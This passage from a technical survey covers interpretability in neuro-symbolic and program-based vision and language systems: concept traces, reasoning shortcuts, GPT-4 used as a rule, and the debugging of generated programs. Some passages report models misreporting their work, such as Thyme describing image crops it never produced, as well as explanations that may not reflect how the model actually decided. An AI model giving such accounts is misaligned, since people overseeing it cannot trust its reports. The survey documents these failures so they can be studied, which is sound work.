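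Subramanian and colleagues found much the same with text. On DROP, a set of questions about written passages, they measured how far each module's output was from the correct words. Training some modules on their intermediate outputs reduced this error from 11.2 to 6.5 and barely changed the quality of the answers. They also tried adding a module called "extract-answer", which answers the whole question in one opaque step. It raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the other modules' error from 6.9 to 9.5. Those modules became less trustworthy because they got no training whenever the program bypassed them.

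More faithful modules only sometimes improved performance on new kinds of question. On the photographs, the least faithful version tended to do best. On text, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the model was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums.

### A cylinder misread as rubber

Large pretrained models can also supply concepts. Stein and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.0 Flash in their study of leaf traits, also prompted large pretrained models to list the objects in CLEVR scenes, then passed the lists to an ordinary program. The program answered 90% of questions correctly with lists from the best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, and 76.5% with lists from Gemini. A network trained through Scallop on final answers reached 75%. Yi and colleagues reached 99.8%, but their perception stage was trained on thousands of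 fully labelled CLEVR scenes, whereas the prompted models were given two examples.

One failure shows how a trace can help locate an error. The question asks for the material of a green cylinder that is the same size as a yellow metal cube. The correct answer is "metal", but the system with Gemini answered "rubber". The list of objects shows that Gemini had misidentified the cylinder's material as rubber. The program was correct, so changing that one entry to "metal" would fix the answer.

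Stein and colleagues argue that plain prompting, in which the model receives the image and question and replies directly, offers no such check. A user who saw "rubber" could not tell whether the model had misidentified the material, picked the wrong cylinder or misinterpreted the question. The model could generate an explanation, but nothing guarantees that it would describe how the model reached the answer. With the program, the recorded material is the value that produced "rubber". The argument is sound about the program, but the cylinder's material is hard to make out in the picture, so a user who looked into the error might not have been able to correct it.

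### Correct answers from wrong symbols

A trace is less useful when the answer is right but the concepts are wrong. Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination, in which a network outputs symbols (their word for concept values) that don't appear to be in the input but lead the program to the correct answer. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and cases where a flawed program can produce the right answer only from wrong symbols.

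They found it in the networks trained through a program. As with the leaves, they selected questions that the Scallop network got right and the system with Gemini got wrong, then checked how often Scallop's symbols were true.

| Task | Scallop's symbols were true |
|---|---|
| CLEVR scenes | 14% |
| Leaves (judged by people) | 16% |
| Family relationships described in text | 0% |

On these questions, the trained network's advantage rarely came from more accurate perception. In a text example, Gemini extracted the stated relationships correctly, but the program's rules were too limited to derive an answer from them. The Scallop network output a made-up fact, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then gave the right answer.

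Because of that selection, these are not overall error rates, and the CLEVR figure may include mistakes that didn't affect the answer. In one scene, the Scallop network listed a large blue sphere as small, but the program ignored that sphere. Gemini got the sphere right but misjudged the size of a cube that the question depended on. Still, a user who saw Scallop's correct answer would have had no reason to suspect that its trained network hadn't learned to tell small from large.

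Prompted models can also be right by luck. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that prompts the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to identify the objects in an image, then applies an exact logical program to its output. The table shows the results with seven objects per image.

| Question | Concepts correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| What is the sum of the two handwritten numbers? | 52.1% | 52.1% |
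| Is the number of ones odd? | 48.8% | 60.3% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? | 62.4% | 92.2% |

Nothing in the model's training rewarded useful misreadings, so the differences come from the questions. Misreading a digit nearly always changes a sum, but two misread digits can cancel out when the answer depends only on whether the sum is odd or even. In the last task, a red cube and a blue cube are enough to make the answer "no", however badly the model reads the other five objects.

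Chen and colleagues then trained the model to recognise objects, using labelled images with only three objects each. On the shape-and-colour task with seven objects, concept accuracy rose by 23 points, to 85.8%, but answer accuracy rose by only five, to 97.4%. Tracking only the answers would have missed most of the improvement in the traces.

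## Leaf species and room types when the program is a call to GPT-4

People could read the programs that answered questions about rendered scenes, even when the input symbols were wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also built two classifiers whose program stage is a call to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, with no written rule. In one, a neural network identifies a leaf's traits and GPT-4 uses them to name the species. In the other, the perception stage lists the objects in a photograph and GPT-4 names the type of room.

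### What GPT-4 receives

The leaf classifier predicts margin, shape and texture, as the decision-tree version does. According to the paper's main text, the program then puts these predictions into a prompt, and GPT-4 identifies the species.

The room classifier assigns a photograph to one of nine types: bedroom, bathroom, dining room, living room, kitchen, lab, office, home lobby or basement. YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf object detector, processes the photograph, and a small network turns its output into names from a list of 45 objects. GPT-4 receives a prompt with up to ten of these names, including repeats, and picks the most likely type of room. For "bed, lamp, lamp, chair", it would presumably answer "bedroom".

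The researchers left YOLOv8 unchanged and trained only the small network, using 830 photographs labelled with the room but not the objects. They trained it with ISED, which needs only the program's answers. They also set GPT-4 to choose the most probable next piece of text at every step, so the same prompt should nearly always get the same reply.

### What the accuracy figures compare

For the end-to-end network and CLIP, the paper reports only the differences from the GPT-4 version's results, so the figures below come from subtracting those differences from the GPT-4 results. CLIP, a pretrained network that matches photographs to category names, had no training on either task.

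| Classifier | Leaf species | Room type |
|---|---|---|
| Perception stage and GPT-4 | 79.95% | 68.59% |
| Perception stage and written tree | 82.32% | not built |
| End-to-end network | 76.13% | 37.17% |
| CLIP | 20.15% | 51.09% |
| Random guessing | 9.1% | 11.1% |

On leaves, the written tree was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, a difference of fewer than three of the 110 test leaves. The standard deviation over ten training runs was 4.2 points with the tree and 5.7 with GPT-4, so the difference could easily be chance. Replacing the readable tree with GPT-4 therefore didn't improve accuracy, but it saved the work of finding or writing a botanical key.

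On room types, the classifier with GPT-4 beat the end-to-end network by 31 points, or about 29 of the 92 test photographs, but this gap combines the effects of pretraining, outside knowledge and splitting the classifier in two. YOLOv8 had already learned to detect everyday objects from other photographs, whereas the end-to-end network was a separate network with seven layers. GPT-4 also contributed what it had learned about rooms from text. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier that uses the same frozen detector and predicts the room directly, but the paper doesn't include one. On leaves, where the perception network started from random weights, the gap was only 3.8 points.

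CLIP's result is also inconclusive. The model was pretrained, but it used none of the task's training photographs and still classified 51% of the rooms correctly.

Results from other training methods suggest that a pretrained detector does not guarantee correct object names. With the same frozen detector and the same call to GPT-4, A-NeSI reached 61% on rooms, IndeCateR reached 13% and NASR reached 2%. If the detector determined the names, the choice of training method would hardly matter, so the names must depend heavily on the small network, which learns them from room labels alone.

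This allows reasoning shortcuts. The small network could learn to output "toilet" whenever it detects a bathtub, and GPT-4 would still answer "bathroom". No training label would correct the mistake. The researchers report how often the predicted room was correct, but not how often the identified objects were.

### What survives and what is lost

GPT-4's only information about a particular leaf or room is the text of the prompt, not the photograph, so the trace contains the complete input to the decision. A user can compare the words in the prompt with the photograph, change one, and run the call again. Unlike the hybrid models for birds, GPT-4 receives no other information from the image that could interfere with the correction.

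The trace also helps to locate a mistake. If the object list is wrong, the perception stage is at fault. If the list is accurate but the predicted room is wrong, either GPT-4 drew a poor conclusion or the list left out something important. For example, a lab and a basement may both contain shelves, tables and chairs, and a list of objects doesn't include the height of the ceiling. Almost a third of the room decisions were wrong, but the paper doesn't break these errors down by cause.

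However, the user can no longer work out a decision in advance, as they could by reading the decision tree. To learn what changing a trait does, they have to change it and run GPT-4 again. They also can't find the rule's blind spots by reading. GPT-4 may share the tree's gap for elliptical mango leaves, or have a different one. To count the possible shortcuts, as the written rules allowed, the user would first have to learn which combinations of traits lead to which species.

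GPT-4 offers one safeguard that the tree lacks. The tree uses trait names only as tags, but GPT-4 has learned what these words mean in ordinary text and would probably not classify a leaf described as "lobed" as basil. The network would have to output a word that GPT-4 associates with the species, though that word could still fail to describe the leaf in the photograph.

### When a table can replace the rule

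The leaf classifier has only 120 possible combinations of traits. Someone could send all of them to GPT-4 and record the replies in a table, which would describe the program stage completely. They could look up any decision, compare the table with the written tree row by row, or search for the shortest set of rules that reproduces it. They could also check whether any species is missing. If no combination led to guava, no perception network could make the classifier label a guava leaf correctly.

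The designer could then replace the black-box call to GPT-4 with the table, which would serve as a written rule. The table wouldn't explain why GPT-4 gave each reply, just as a decision tree doesn't explain why its author chose its rules.

Making the table would take almost no extra work. ISED ran the leaf program 100 times for each of the 330 training photographs on each of up to 30 passes through the data. That is up to 990,000 runs on 120 possible inputs, so saving GPT-4's replies during training would probably fill most of the table.

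*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) builds such tables deliberately. Before training, the method runs the program on all its possible inputs, or a sample of them, and then trains the network with a compressed version of the resulting table. It was applied to both GPT-4 tasks, and on rooms it got the best result of the methods compared. It was designed to make training faster and more accurate, but a reader could also use a full, uncompressed table to see what the program does.

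The method has a limit that also matters for inspection. When the full table is too large, the user has to break the program into smaller ones, each with its own table. A sum of four digits is easy to break into two smaller sums that are then added, but a call to GPT-4 is much harder to break up because nobody knows which smaller steps would reproduce its answers.

The room classifier has far too many inputs for a complete table. If a list can contain up to ten objects from 45, with repeats allowed and order ignored, the number of possible lists is

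$$\binom{55}{10} = 29{,}248{,}649{,}430$$

Trying every list of objects at 100 prompts per second would take more than nine years. Choi and colleagues prepared and compressed the tables for each task in less than a minute, so they can't have tried them all.

The size of the table depends mostly on how much the perception stage is allowed to pass on:

| Input to GPT-4 | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
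| Margin, shape and texture of a leaf | 120 |
| Up to two objects, order ignored | 1,081 |
| Up to three objects, order ignored | 17,296 |
| Up to ten objects, order ignored | 29 billion |
| Up to ten objects, order counted | 35 quadrillion |

A designer who wanted to inspect the program stage could therefore limit the list to three objects. The full table of lists and answers would then have 17,296 rows, and filling it would take about three minutes at 100 prompts per second. That is too many rows to read, but the designer could search them, for example for every list that contains a bed and doesn't lead to "bedroom". The limit might well lower accuracy, since three objects give less information about a room than ten.

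Testing can also explain GPT-4's decision about one photograph without showing how it will classify the next. Suppose the list for a photograph contains ten different objects and GPT-4 answers "kitchen". Removing the objects one at a time takes ten calls. If only removing "refrigerator" changes the answer, the decision depended on the refrigerator, at least while the other nine objects were listed. Trying every selection from the ten takes 2^10 = 1,024 calls and shows exactly how the answer depends on which objects are listed.

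Random sampling can put an upper limit on how often the program as a whole fails. If a tester tries 1,000 randomly chosen lists and finds no failures, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of lists of that kind cause one. That may be enough for a low-stakes task such as sorting holiday photographs. But reading a rule can reveal a rare failure that a sample of 1,000 would probably miss, and a sample provides little evidence about lists unlike the ones it contains.

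### A prompt that seems to run backwards

The leaf prompt in the paper's appendix does not match the description in its main text. The instructions describe GPT-4 as an expert in classifying species from margin, shape and texture, but the question starts with a plant name and asks GPT-4 to classify it into one of the margins, shapes or textures. The notes are consistent with the plant name being the input, since they give it as a single item from the list of 11 species and give the traits as complete lists of options.

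This could be an error in the appendix. If the prompt is accurate, though, the program would use GPT-4 to look up the margin, shape and texture of each of the 11 species. It would then compare these 33 short answers with the traits the network predicted for the photograph.

The leaf program would then be much easier to inspect than one would expect of a "black-box call". A botanist could check 33 words against field guides in a few minutes and correct any that were wrong. Some would probably need attention, because species vary and the prompt allows only one answer per trait. Mango leaves, for instance, can have either of two margins, but the table would hold only one.

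How much the table constrains the network depends on the comparison step, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues don't describe. Suppose a leaf must match all three traits of a species exactly. At most 11 of the 120 combinations would then produce an answer. If the 11 descriptions are all different, a network that classifies every leaf correctly could use only one code, compared with 1.7 billion under the written tree. Every trait would receive a training signal for every species, including the shape and texture of basil. If two species share a description, the program can't tell them apart, however well the network is trained.

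Even a single code determines only the words, not what the network responds to in the photograph. If the program instead picks the species with the most similar description, many combinations could again produce the same answer.

### Order, wording and model versions

A written rule that checks for a bed gives the same answer wherever "bed" appears in the list. GPT-4 receives the list as a sentence, and the design doesn't ensure that it gives the same reply to "bed, desk, chair" and "desk, chair, bed". Ten different objects can appear in 3,628,800 orders. Choosing the most probable text at every step makes GPT-4 consistent when the prompt is identical, but doesn't ensure consistency when the order changes. The paper's experiments don't test reordered lists.

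Designers can remove this problem by sorting the names alphabetically before every call. The order may still affect the reply, but each collection of objects will have only one order, so a user who corrects an object won't accidentally change the arrangement too. It is less obvious whether designers should remove repeated names, because eight chairs suggest a dining room more strongly than one chair does, and that information would be lost.

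Wording matters for the same reason, since an edit that would be cosmetic in a written rule can change the rule when the program is a language model. The decision tree works the same way whether a texture is called "medium", as in the paper, or "rough", as on DebugML. GPT-4's output could change, because "rough" describes the surface of a leaf and "medium" hardly describes anything. The room labels also vary, with "house lobby" in the paper's main text and "home lobby" in the prompt.

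Unlike a decision tree saved in a text file, the program can also change without anyone editing it. The paper names a dated version of GPT-4 for leaves, gpt-4-1106-preview, but gives only "gpt-4o" for rooms. If a provider updates or withdraws the model behind a name, the classifier may give different answers for the same lists of concepts, or stop working.

The perception network makes this worse because it has learned to produce words that worked with one model. Suppose it describes every lemon leaf as "serrulate" because the old model returned "lemon" for that word. If a new model associates "serrulate" with another species, lemon leaves will be misclassified, even if the new model is more accurate about botany. The driving example had the same problem with ambulances.

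A saved table would protect the leaf classifier completely from changes to the model, since the classifier would no longer need to call it. For rooms, a designer could save a few thousand lists with the model's replies and rerun them whenever the model changes. That would show whether the program had changed, but not every list for which its answer was different.

### Asking GPT-4 for its reasons

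Neither prompt asks GPT-4 to explain its answer. The room prompt asks for "short single responses", and the leaf prompt ends with "Give your answer without explanation." The traces from these two systems therefore contain no stated reasons, and they don't show whether GPT-4 could describe the rule that nobody can read.

Adding explanations would be easy, but, as Stein and colleagues warned, nothing guarantees that they would be faithful. A language model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have influenced it. An explanation that comes first can influence the answer, but the model may still rely on something the explanation leaves out. Asking for reasons first also changes the prompt, so the new answers may differ from the ones the perception network was trained on.

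Splitting the classifier makes stated reasons easier to test. Suppose GPT-4 is given "serrate, ovate, smooth" and writes that the leaf is basil because of its serrate margin. This implies that changing the margin should change the answer and that changing the texture should not. There are five other margins, four other shapes and three other textures, so 12 more calls cover every change to a single trait. If GPT-4 answers lemon for "serrate, ovate, leathery", its explanation omitted texture, which affected the answer.

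The same test is much harder when a model receives the photograph directly. We can replace words in a prompt one at a time, but we can't change a leaf's margin in a picture and be sure that the shape, lighting and background stay exactly the same. The test has limits, because two traits might matter only in combination, and an explanation could match the model's behaviour without describing the calculation behind it. But matching the behaviour is most of what an explanation needs to do for someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

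After the 12 calls, however, the user already has the information the explanation was supposed to provide. For leaves, the table is more complete and more reliable than anything GPT-4 could write about itself. Stated reasons are more useful for rooms, where they could help the user choose which of the ten objects to test first.

An explanation from GPT-4 can also make a wrong concept more convincing. If the network labels a smooth-edged leaf "serrate", GPT-4 can write that it chose basil because basil leaves have toothed edges. The explanation would correctly describe the program stage but be wrong about the leaf. A user who read the explanation instead of checking the photograph would be worse off than one who saw only the three traits.

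### Moving the language model to the perception stage

The opposite arrangement keeps the rules explicit and uses a pretrained model to describe the input. When Stein and colleagues did this with the leaf tree, the best prompted model scored about 31 points lower than the trained networks.

They argue that prompted models should lose less accuracy when the images change. When they added 3% random noise to the leaf photographs, accuracy fell by 11 points with a trained network and by six with a prompted model. But the trained network started from over 80%, and their prompted models started from 51% at most. Each lost roughly an eighth of its correct answers, so the prompted model's advantage on leaves is small or absent. The gap was much larger on handwritten formulas, where the trained network lost 21 points and the prompted model lost six.

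This arrangement still has an unreadable part, but in a different place. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) describes *NeSyGPT*, a system that combines learned logical rules with BLIP, a pretrained vision-language model. NeSyGPT's designers call the rules naturally interpretable but acknowledge that BLIP is difficult to interpret and that they can't make strong claims about its future behaviour.

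Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, put a language model inside the decision tree. At each branching point, the model receives the image or text with a written instruction, and its reply determines which branch to follow. An instruction might describe how two groups of animals differ in their ears and tails. A reader can see the tree's structure and read every instruction.

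Another model writes the instructions from labelled examples, summarising how the categories differ. The training procedure then finds the point in the tree where the most mistakes occur, adds a branch there, and has the model write instructions for the examples that reach it. Most of the finished trees gave an answer within three steps.

The researchers tested the method on creatures from Palworld, a video game released after most existing models' training data was collected. The models were therefore unlikely to know the creatures by name, so the instructions had to contain the knowledge needed to tell them apart. In the leaf classifier, by contrast, the botanical knowledge is inside GPT-4, where nobody can read it.

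Wang and colleagues compared their trees with ProtoTree, which tests at each branch whether a small patch from a training image appears in the new one. They also asked people to classify the creatures by following the learned programs.

| Program | Accuracy when a computer ran it | Accuracy when people followed it |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 84.3% | 72.7% |
| Tree with instructions written by GPT-4V | 95.7% | 90.4% |

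People scored about 12 points lower than the computer when they followed image patches, and about five points lower when they followed written instructions. GPT-4V wrote the instructions, but a different model, Gemini, applied them, which is further evidence that the useful knowledge was in the text. The quality of the writing mattered, because trees with instructions written by Gemini reached only 84.8%, about the same as ProtoTree.

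Breaking the decision into steps also helped. On the game images, the tree with Gemini's instructions beat the best single-prompt method by about 20 points. On text tasks with GPT-3.5, the advantage was about five points. Wang and colleagues observed that models made more errors when one instruction contained many conditions.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people can use a program containing calls to a language model. But some of it appears to rest on very few raters or test images, since human accuracy for one group of creatures was 75% with a spread of 25 points. Also, even if people reach the right answer by following an instruction, the model may not follow it in the same way. The instruction might mention a creature's tail while the model relies on its overall colour. Testing this would require images that differ only in the tail.

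In the leaf classifier, GPT-4 applies an unknown rule to three words. In Wang and colleagues' trees, the model receives a known instruction, but it also receives an entire photograph, and anything in the photograph can affect which branch it chooses. A user can overrule that choice and follow the other branch, but they can't correct a list of traits, because the system doesn't produce one.

A classifier can also use a language model only during training. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), a model writes features as short pieces of code, which a decision tree then uses. When the tree needs a new branch, the model receives the path of decisions leading to that point, sometimes with training examples, and proposes features that could separate the remaining cases. The experiments covered chess positions, images of digits and clothing, and texts written by people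 or by AI. The trained classifier is ordinary code that makes no language model calls, so none of its rules are hidden. Its features may not be concepts, however. A function that counts the dark pixels in the lower left of an image is readable, but it may mean no more to a user than a number inside a neural network.

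## Generated programs that call vision-language models

The programs for rendered scenes were built from 40 kinds of step and ran on lists from a perception stage trained on those scenes. Large language models made a looser arrangement possible, in which a language model writes a short program for each question. The program calls a pretrained vision model when a step needs the image and uses ordinary code for the rest. This requires no further training, but each program is new, so nobody has checked it before it runs.

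*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, one of the first such systems. VisProg gives GPT-3 example questions with hand-written programs, followed by a new question, and GPT-3 writes a program in the same style without seeing the image. These programs can use 20 kinds of step. Some are plain code, such as cropping a picture or counting boxes, while others call a neural network, such as an object detector or ViLT, a model that answers questions about images.

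*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) lets the language model write unrestricted Python. It prompts Codex, a model trained on code, with a description of each available function but not its code.

### One program, line by line

In one example, Surís and colleagues ask how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair. The generated program finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children, rounding down. With eight muffins and two children, it returns 4. It would also have returned 4 if the detector had reported a ninth muffin that wasn't there, so a user who wants to know whether the program worked has to check the detector's bounding boxes too.

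Another request, "Drink with zero alcohol", led to a program that uses three different models:

| Step | Carried out by | Can a person read how it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Find every drink in the photograph | GLIP, an object detector | No, black-box call |
| Take the drinks one at a time | Python | Yes |
| Name the drink | BLIP-2, a vision-language model | No, black-box call |
| Say whether a drink with that name has alcohol | GPT-3 | No, black-box call |
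| Check whether the reply is "no" | Python | Yes |
| If it is, return this drink and stop | Python | Yes |

Before this program runs, a reader can see that it returns only one drink, even if the photograph shows three without alcohol. The code also shows that the program determines whether a drink is alcoholic from its name alone, because GPT-3 never receives the picture.

Suppose the photograph shows one bottle of alcohol-free beer. BLIP-2 names it "beer", GPT-3 replies "yes", and the program returns nothing. The trace contains both replies, so a user can see that GPT-3's reply was reasonable for beer and that BLIP-2's name was incomplete. Changing the name to "alcohol-free beer" and rerunning the last steps would probably fix the result.

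Reading a program can also reveal faulty logic. One of the hand-written example programs in VisProg's prompt checks whether a traffic cone is white by querying ViLT for the cone's colour and comparing the output with "white". For a cone with orange and white stripes, ViLT might well output "orange", and the program would then return "no".

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", because Python computes the result from the recorded values. This is true of the steps that Python carries out, but it doesn't guarantee that a call to a model does what its name suggests. The "find" and "filter" modules had the same problem. Gross mismatches between name and behavior are less likely with pretrained models, since GLIP, for example, learned to detect objects rather than to help a later module reach the right answer.

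### When one call does all the work

A program can meet this guarantee and still explain nothing. In the muffin example, a language model could have written a single line that sends the whole question to BLIP-2 and returns the reply. That line is easy to read and its trace is faithful, but the trace contains only the question and the answer, which the user would have had without a program.

Surís and colleagues argued that interpretability had helped performance, so it matters how interpretable real programs are. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, ViperGPT answered 48.1% correctly and BLIP-2 alone answered 44.7%. On OK-VQA, whose questions also require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and BLIP-2 45.9%. VisProg had a similar advantage over ViLT on a sample of GQA, scoring 50.5% against 47.8%, but only with a majority vote over five runs. A single run with randomly chosen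 examples scored 48.2%.

Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, tested where ViperGPT's advantage came from. Surís and colleagues had chosen a different set of functions for each task, but Khandelwal and colleagues gave Codex the full set every time. They then ran versions without BLIP-2 and with BLIP-2 as the only model. The table shows their average scores over four open-ended and two multiple-choice question sets.

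| System | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone, no program | 59.7% | 31.6% |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 58.8% | 44.5% |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 49.1% | 38.2% |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 54.3% | 53.3% |

On open-ended questions, the programs were no more accurate than BLIP-2 by itself. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that ViperGPT's average gain over BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA fell from 8.7 points to −0.8 when it had to use the same functions for every task. The 8.7 is somewhat inflated because BLIP-2 scored lower in their runs than in the original paper; with the original scores, the gain was 4.7 points. The researchers also lacked the original task-specific prompts, so part of the drop may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the choice of functions.

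Much of the programs' apparent advantage on multiple-choice questions may come from how ViperGPT selected an option. It used another language model to match the program's answer to the nearest option, whereas BLIP-2 picked the option to which it assigned the highest probability. On A-OKVQA, BLIP-2 answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the open-ended format but only 26.2% in the multiple-choice format.

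The version without BLIP-2 kept 84% of ViperGPT's open-ended performance when a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, but only about half under the datasets' own rules, which require matching words. The first figure suggests that the other functions can account for much of the performance. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the language model was right in 93% of the cases where the two scoring methods disagreed, but they checked this on other versions of the system.

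When BLIP-2 was the only model available, the generated programs often called it once and stopped. Some systems also send the whole question to a vision-language model whenever a generated program crashes, and 21% of ViperGPT's programs for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, failed to run. If such a system doesn't record when it does this, a user may read the program without knowing that the answer came from a single call to the model.

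Khandelwal and colleagues also replaced the program with a language model that generated questions for BLIP-2 one at a time and then produced the final answer. This method reached about 92% of the comparable ViperGPT version's performance on open-ended questions and beat it on multiple-choice questions by 4 points on A-OKVQA and 17 on ScienceQA. Both methods produce readable intermediate answers. The Python program has to compute its result from them, but the language model can give a final answer that doesn't depend on them.

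### Finding and fixing mistakes

Gupta and Kembhavi tested whether traces help people correct a system. VisProg displays the input and output of every step, including the boxes and crops. After looking at these displays, Gupta and Kembhavi reworded instructions that had failed. For example, they changed "item" to "kitchen appliance" to give the detector a more specific target, and "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM" so that GPT-3 would retrieve the right name.

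| Task | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Naming people and objects in photographs (F1) | 63.7 | 75.7 |
| Editing photographs (share correct) | 59.8% | 66.4% |

These are useful gains, but the test was small, with 100 naming instructions and 107 editing instructions, and it had no comparison group that reworded instructions after seeing only the wrong result. Someone might try "Most recent CEO of IBM" without seeing a trace. Rewording also makes the language model write a new program, so it tests whether a user can get a better result, not whether correcting one recorded value has the right effect.

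Gupta and Kembhavi also used the displays to diagnose errors. They inspected about 100 cases per task and found that faulty programs were the main cause of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the cases. On NLVR2, the task with two photographs and a sentence, they estimated that replacing ViLT with a better model could improve performance by up to 24%.

Software can also use a trace to find and fix errors. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, examined 300 ViperGPT results and attributed 58% of the errors to the program's logic. They then trained two language models. The critic reads the program and the value each line produced, then marks the faulty part, and the refiner rewrites that part. In their example, the question is whether all the skiers' jackets are the same colour. The program returns "yes" even though its list of colours has two entries, so the critic can identify the last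 line as wrong.

To get training data, they took programs that had produced correct answers and damaged them, which gave about 47,700 pairs of working and broken programs. They also trained a version that saw only the code, so the effect of the trace is clear. These are averages over six sets of questions:

| | Code only | Code and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Critic correctly judged whether the program was right | 66.5% | 74.1% |
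| Refiner repaired a wrong program | 30.7% | 31.8% |

The trace made errors easier to detect but barely easier to repair. The critic marked the right place in 74% of 59 manually checked cases. The refiner's success rate ranged from 10% on counting questions to 57% on one of the tasks of locating a described object. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, and the debugger also improved programs from larger models whose programs it had not been trained on, including GPT-3.5.

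When Wu and colleagues prompted a small language model, without special training, to debug programs using their traces, average accuracy fell slightly. Their trained debugger does not receive the image. It can detect that two colours contradict a "yes", but if the vision model had wrongly called both jackets red, the trace would have shown no contradiction.

Wrong programs are harder to notice when their answers are right. Wu and colleagues read 100 programs that had given the correct answer from each of four training sets. Between 13% and 19% were wrong in three of the sets, and 40% were wrong in NLVR2, where the answer is always true or false and a bad program will often be right by chance. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of the programs that gave correct answers were wrong. Such programs are the counterpart of reasoning shortcuts, but the fault is in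 the program instead of the concepts, and a reader can find it without looking at the image, which isn't possible with a reasoning shortcut.

A faulty program can give the right answer for one image by luck, so *ViUniT* automatically creates more images, each with the answer a correct program should give. The muffin program, for instance, would have to return 3 for a picture of six muffins and two children. *PropTest* (2024) has a language model write code that checks visual properties of a proposed solution. For a question about colour, the code might check that the answer is a colour. These methods could catch a faulty program without anyone reading it, but the tests also come from models and can be wrong.

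### Successors that write code while looking at the image

In VisProg and ViperGPT, the model that writes the program never receives the image. Many newer systems use one vision-language model to process the image, write code to crop or rotate it, process the result, and answer. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) places one of these systems, Thyme, in the same family as VisProg and ViperGPT. However, using one model for all these steps makes the trace much weaker evidence of how the system reached its answer.

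In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system's image crops supported its answers on V*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. A system that found the object should have made a crop that contains it. They had GPT-4o check every crop, and counted an answer as supported if at least one crop showed something the question asked about.

| System | Correct answers | Correct and supported by a crop |
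|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, used directly | 75.0% | no crops |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% |

More than half of Pixel-Reasoner's correct answers came with crops of the wrong part of the image. Thyme made crops in fewer than 10% of cases, but its text often referred to a cropped image that it had never produced, so a user who read only the text would wrongly believe that it had made one.

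Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer. They trained their own system, CodeV, with an added reward for each useful crop. A second model judges the crop from the question and the image alone, so CodeV can't earn the reward by describing a bad crop persuasively. The added reward raised the share of supported answers without lowering accuracy, but it worked less well on larger images. On HRBench-8K, CodeV answered 71.3% of questions correctly, but only 13.3% of its answers were both correct and supported.

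CodeV scored about 10 points higher on V* than Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. Little of this gain can be credited to the crops, because a version trained only on final answers gradually stopped using code, reasoned in text instead, and still reached 82.7%. These are all small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

To test whether the crops affect the answers, Hou and colleagues blanked out every crop the systems made. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 86% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 10%. For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, the answer changed in 5% and 2% of cases. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. Its reasoning does seem to respond to them, but its answer rarely depends on them, because the model still has the whole photograph and can answer without them. This helps accuracy but makes the decision harder to inspect. In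 VisProg's traffic-cone program, ViLT receives only the crop, so it can't use the rest of the photograph when the crop is wrong.

### Checkpoints between opaque steps

Yang proposes "generative interpretability", which would require AI systems that take actions to have checkpoints, or readable intermediate states. Each checkpoint must correspond to a concept people understand, without a separate tool to interpret it. Later steps must also depend on the checkpoint, so that changing its value always affects what follows.

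Yang's example is a system that handles refund requests, with a checkpoint at the refund amount because mistakes there are costly for the company. Suppose a customer paid $40 and the checkpoint shows $400. An employee, or a simple rule that compares the amount with the receipt, can correct it before the company pays the refund, while an explanation produced afterwards would come too late to prevent the overpayment.

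Yang argues that weaker requirements aren't enough. A language model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation, so editing the text doesn't reliably change the result. A concept bottleneck model exposes only one intermediate result, which isn't enough to show which part of a longer computation went wrong. In the drink program, a reader can check the boxes, the name and the reply about alcohol separately, and so tell three possible faults apart.

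According to Yang, requiring the whole network to be readable would be too restrictive. A network with d internal dimensions can represent far more than d concepts by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If every direction had to stand for exactly one concept with no overlap, the network could represent only d concepts. Checkpoints leave most of the network free to use the more efficient, overlapping arrangement.

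This is a position paper and reports no experiment showing that such a system works at scale. Yang acknowledges that most existing examples are small and limited to one field, and that nobody has built a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Generated programs avoid part of this problem by naming their own intermediate values. But a language model can also generate the one-line muffin program, which has no intermediate values to inspect, so someone has to decide which values the program must record.

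A checkpoint shows the value the system reached but not why it reached it. If the refund system offers $20 to customers who write politely and $40 to those who threaten to complain, each amount may be within company policy. An auditor who looked at one case would approve it, and would see the pattern only by comparing many cases.

Yang's second condition is also limited, because changing a value can affect later steps without controlling the result, as happened with CodeV's crops. In the refund system, correcting the amount to $40 would fix the payment if the payment step reads only that amount. But if a language model writes the customer's email from the original conversation, the email could still promise $400.

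The refund amount is an unusually good checkpoint because the company can compare it with a receipt. A checkpoint at a leaf's texture would have no such reference, because people hardly agreed on the texture.

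## Eye scans and skin lesions: a readable middle step before an opaque diagnosis

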